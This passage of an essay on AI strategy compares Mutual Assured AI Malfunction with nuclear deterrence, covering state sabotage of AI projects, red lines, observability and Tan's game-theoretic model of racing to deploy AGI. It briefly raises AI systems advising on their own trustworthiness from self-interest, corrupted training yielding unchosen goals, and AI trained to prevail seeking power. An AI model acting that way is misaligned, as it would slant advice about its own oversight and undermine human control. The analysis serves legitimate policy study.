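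The just-in-time approach has this problem too, because it recommends leaving much of the work on superintelligent systems to later AI. A later AI system may have a stake in the question of how far people should trust AI systems. One safeguard would be to compare the answers of several systems from different companies, as governments sometimes give two groups of analysts the same intelligence. It is hard to say how independent the answers would be. When Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different answers about escalation, but none did on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. Models could agree because they had all found the right answer or because they had all been trained on the same texts.

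## What happens when deterrence theory is applied to AI

Some strategists have based their theories of AI competition on nuclear deterrence theory. The most developed attempt is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in early 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing an attack. If deterrence theory works for AI with a few changes, macrostrategists can reuse much of a settled field. If it fails, where it fails should show which differences between the two fields matter.

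### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM starts from the prediction that if a country came close to building superintelligence, any rival government able to wreck the project would try to do so before it succeeded. A country that kept control of the system might use it to dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. Promises would not help much, because rivals would have little reason to trust them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia.

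The hope is that governments would foresee this and not make the attempt. The proposal describes a ladder of responses that starts with covert interference in training runs, moves on to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and ends with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. It is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next.

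Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to work because AI projects are vulnerable. Training the most capable systems takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to hide easily underground. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could defend against all this, but it would lose ground to competitors while it did.

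Under MAIM, governments should keep the balance stable by telling each other what they would not tolerate, agreeing on inspections, and not protecting their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. AI projects in this analogy correspond to cities, which the stable nuclear balance left exposed, rather than to the weapons that Wohlstetter wanted to protect.

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less closely than its name implies, as Hendrycks and Khoja admit. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, MAIM also has to last only some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify, while mutual assured destruction has helped to prevent nuclear war for most of a century.

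Hendrycks and Khoja use these differences to answer *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and that a victim may not know who did it. Their answer is that a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start, whoever makes it fail. This is a fair answer to the point about attribution, but if MAIM does not work like mutual assured destruction, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is no evidence that MAIM would work.

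### Seeing how close a rival is

To deter something, a government has to be able to tell when it has happened. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to accept that the American nuclear monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence, according to Iskander Rehman's Modern War Institute essay on AI and nuclear weapons. Rehman doubts that anything like those filters will exist for superintelligence, and expects people to recognise it gradually, perhaps some time after it arrives.

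AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the same difficulty its main objection to MAIM, which assumes that major powers are closely tracking each other's progress. The fullest treatment is *Refining MAIM* (2025) by David Abecassis, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but writes here for himself. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from the work of the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr. Three of them concern the red line, the act that triggers the threatened response. A rival must be unable to do the harmful thing without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and both sides must know where it is.

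Fully automated AI research does badly on all three. Companies already use AI for programming, so a rival could move quickly from a permitted use to a forbidden one, in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, creates other problems. A model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training it.

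METR's researchers studied Anthropic from inside the company and still could not say with much confidence how far progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement without the company's cooperation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because the government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something other than dangerous AI projects until its rival let inspectors in. But governments tend to resist blackmail, and nobody seems to have tried this kind before.

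Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the power grid. Governments could make their lines clearer over time by talking, and early acts of sabotage would also serve as a warning.

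The power grid is a good example of a red line whose position is vague, but it is easy to monitor because everyone would notice a blackout. By contrast, an intelligence recursion could begin inside a data centre and look like ordinary work from outside.

This objection comes mostly from how the technology changes. A nuclear test was a single event, and a government that missed it could still count missiles and bombers. Rendall and colleagues note that governments cannot count AI this way and that current measures of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Any threshold that governments agreed on would probably need revising as the systems improved.

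### What sabotage could achieve

Even if governments could see each other's AI projects clearly, they would also need to be able to stop one, and Abecassis thinks they could mostly only delay it. Developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier copy of a model if something spoils it. He estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites with different equipment and operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. Missiles would do more damage, but a government might not dare to use them. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them, though he admits the sample is small.

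A simple calculation shows why delay may not deter. Let G be what a state expects to gain from dominance, I the cost of its project, and s the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. A state that tries can expect (1 − s)G − I on average, so it should give up only when

s > 1 − I/G

If the prize is worth ten times the cost of the project, sabotage has to work 90 percent of the time to deter it, and 99 percent of the time if the prize is worth a hundred times the cost. Nuclear retaliation never had to be so reliable. When the damage D from retaliation is a hundred times the gain G from attacking, a chance of retaliation p above 1 percent is enough, because p × D is then greater than G.

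Rehman, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Karl Mueller made a similar point in a 2025 commentary on the proposal, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that halts its AI programme loses about as much as it would if rivals sabotaged the programme, so it may as well continue. To make continuing clearly worse than stopping, rivals would have to threaten other things the country values. According to the MIRI essay, such threats are more dangerous because they could escalate to general war. The essay also gives one reason for optimism, which is that leaders are often cautious and some might hold back from an expensive gamble even if the average result favoured it.

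Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. Refusing inspections and ignoring early sabotage would also reveal its intentions. These advantages would make the race slower and more visible, but the proposal's main attraction was a balance in which nobody would race.

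The weakness comes from disagreement over what winning an AI race would bring. American and Soviet leaders, by contrast, both believed that nothing they could win was worth a full-scale nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get a decisive lead in AI, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of that size into an overwhelming one. If it could, rivals would have a strong motive for sabotage, but the leading state would have an equally strong motive to persist. If it couldn't, the threat of sabotage would deter more easily, but governments would have less reason to risk carrying it out.

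Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work", and compare this with the danger in nuclear crises that somebody has not got the message. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies will be aware of the stakes, and that they spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it anyway. This makes minor sabotage likely, but it is weaker evidence that a president would order a missile strike on a data centre in China, which has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would order such a strike, though they allow that one might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival's systems were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

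### Whether AI projects will stay exposed

MAIM depends on AI development needing large, visible and poorly defended sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it will need them indefinitely. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware needed for a given level of ability, and developers are learning to spread training over several sites. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips a project needs falls by a factor of three every year. A system that takes a million chips today would then take about 4,000 in five years. Analysts could hardly miss a million-chip site on satellite photographs, but a 4,000-chip site might look like any other data centre.

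Defences may also improve. A well-funded project could use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in its software, and a government could guard the project's buildings. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a rival could enforce the balance only with missiles. It might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced system was being trained there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence is probably temporary and would slow AI progress but not stop it for good. They do not reject it, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

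Hendrycks and Khoja would accept that MAIM is temporary, since they intend it as a stopgap. But its value then depends on what governments do with the time it gives them, and they could not know how long that would be. Nuclear strategists had a more stable premise, that cities would remain vulnerable.

The laboratories that MAIM would leave open to sabotage mostly belong to private companies, and Rehman notes that the United States has not said how it would treat a foreign attack on one of them. He suggests that it may have to declare some of them off limits. This would help protect the country's technology, but it would remove the exposure that MAIM relies on. Companies also have their own reasons to improve security, and defences that stop criminals from stealing a model can also keep out a foreign government trying to sabotage one. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme,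 such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' systems.

The effects of attacking an AI system are also harder to predict than those of attacking a missile. Rehman worries that an enemy feeding false data to AI used in nuclear command could damage whatever keeps the system obedient. The same worry applies to covert sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder. Corrupting a training run might produce a system that fails, as the saboteur intends, or one that works but has goals nobody chose.

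Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that governments locked in mutual deterrence could train their AI systems to prevail over an adversary, which would encourage the systems to seek power. They add that governments might do this even without mutual deterrence.

### Why waiting may offer no protection

MAIM is meant to give a government confidence that it can hold back safely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) looks at a race in which governments lack that confidence. Tan, a finance researcher, compares the decision to launch a nuclear first strike with the decision to deploy AGI first.

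In the nuclear case, a state that strikes first pays a cost I. With probability p it disarms its rival and wins a prize V, and otherwise the rival retaliates and does damage D. (In the deterrence formula p was the chance of retaliation, which here is 1 − p.) If the state waits, nothing happens, and it gets 0. Striking is worthwhile when pV − (1 − p)D − I is greater than 0, so the prize has to be larger than

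V = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize has to be worth about 12 if the strike's chance of success, p, is 90 percent, and 102 if it is 50 percent. A secure second strike brings p close to zero, which makes the required prize enormous. More destructive weapons also raise the required prize because they increase D.

In the AI race, p is the chance that the system is safe. A state that deploys first wins V if it is, and suffers D if it is not. But an unsafe system harms everyone, so a state that waits while its rival deploys also suffers D with probability 1 − p. The expected damage is the same whether a state leads or follows. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, because the damage drops out of the comparison. If the winner takes everything, being first is better whenever the prize is larger than

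V = I/p

| Chance of success (p) | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |

Suppose p is 0.5 and the prize is 50. A state that deploys can expect 25 from the prize, minus 50 for the possible disaster and 1 for the cost, a loss of 26. A state that lets its rival deploy can expect a loss of 50. So it deploys, although both states would do better if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". At p = 0.5 it runs from 2 to 102. If the disaster were twice as bad, it would run from 2 to 202, so a worse disaster makes more races irrational but doesn't stop any of them.

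The result depends heavily on what Tan assumes about the rival. In the nuclear calculation, a state that waits keeps the peace. In the AI calculation, its rival goes ahead. Let q be the chance that the rival will act if the state waits, as in the earlier model of surprise attack. Waiting then costs q(1 − p)D on average, and the prize that makes deploying worthwhile is

V = (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D)/p

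With p = 0.5, the formula gives 2 when the rival is certain to deploy, 12 when the chance is 90 percent, 52 when it is 50 percent and 102 when the rival will certainly wait. Tan's nuclear and AI cases are its two extremes. The size of the disaster stops mattering only when the rival is certain to go ahead, and the strategists of the 1950s worried about surprise attack because they feared they were close to that case.

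Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun. He contrasts his paper with a 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which models the choice before a race starts. They find that restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Whether states are already racing is a factual question. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they did not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and pointed out that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip export restrictions. Washington tightened them again in November.

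If the follower gets a share S of the benefits, the required prize becomes I/((1 − 2S)p), which grows without limit as S approaches one half. Tan therefore suggests that the leader promise part of the gains to its rival. For p = 0.5 and the same values of I and D, the leader would have to promise 49.5 percent to make deployment wait until it benefits the two states together. It is hard to imagine either government promising this, or the other believing it.

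Tan's calculation also assumes that both sides have the same chance of building a safe system. If a developer thinks its own chance is 60 percent and its rival's is 50 percent, the danger reappears in the calculation as a reason to hurry. With D = 100, the required prize is then (1 − 10)/0.6, or −15, so the developer would deploy even if it expected to gain nothing for itself. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. The effect reverses if a developer thinks its rival is more likely to build a safe system, but developers rarely say they think that.

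One of the model's predictions has already been partly tested. Tan expects that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise people's estimates of D. Yet OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. The pauses were short, so the prediction may still hold over a longer period. OpenAI probably also bore much of the harm from the incident itself, through scrutiny and damage to its reputation. A private loss does not cancel out in the model, and Tan's other remedy is to create one by making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the damage that the disaster would do to each state, which Tan accepts nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would still help.

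The formula with q also gives MAIM some support. A state in Tan's model can only deploy or wait, but under MAIM it can also sabotage its rival. If sabotage worked half the time, q would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the required prize would rise from 2 to 52. Even if sabotage is too unreliable to discourage an ambitious government, it might reassure a cautious one that it can wait. That reassurance would not last if sabotage only delayed the rival. The calculation also leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war.

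Inspections help less than MAIM's proponents hope. Tan agrees that a state has no need to hurry if it can see that its rival is years from finishing. But if it sees that its rival has nearly finished, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### What carries over from nuclear strategy

Wohlstetter and Schelling asked what would survive a first move, whether a threat is believable, and what each side loses by waiting. These questions are still useful for AI, and Abecassis found most of MAIM's weaknesses by going through a similar list. But describing AI competition in the same terms as nuclear competition does not make it stable. The nuclear balance held because each side was safe as long as the other waited, and each could see roughly what the other had. Anyone who claims that AI competition will be stable has to show that these conditions hold for AI, or find others that would have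 the same effect.

MAIM's supporters do not seem to have published a substantially revised version since Hendrycks and Khoja's reply in September 2025. Rendall and colleagues still cite the original paper and critics from that year. The debate reached its current positions in about six months and has hardly moved since. This looks like a small case of settling by stalemate, but many of the disputes are about facts that could change, such as how well companies protect their systems, how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence, and how long developers will need huge data centres.

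Some of the critics propose a different design. The MIRI essay recommends drawing red lines much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit based on computing power, a problem that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise about MAIM and that the treaty would share.

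Hendrycks and Khoja hope that discussing thresholds will make vague red lines clearer, and the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing gives the two governments a place to do that. But when Bessent described its agenda, he did not mention what either government would do if the other came close to superintelligence.
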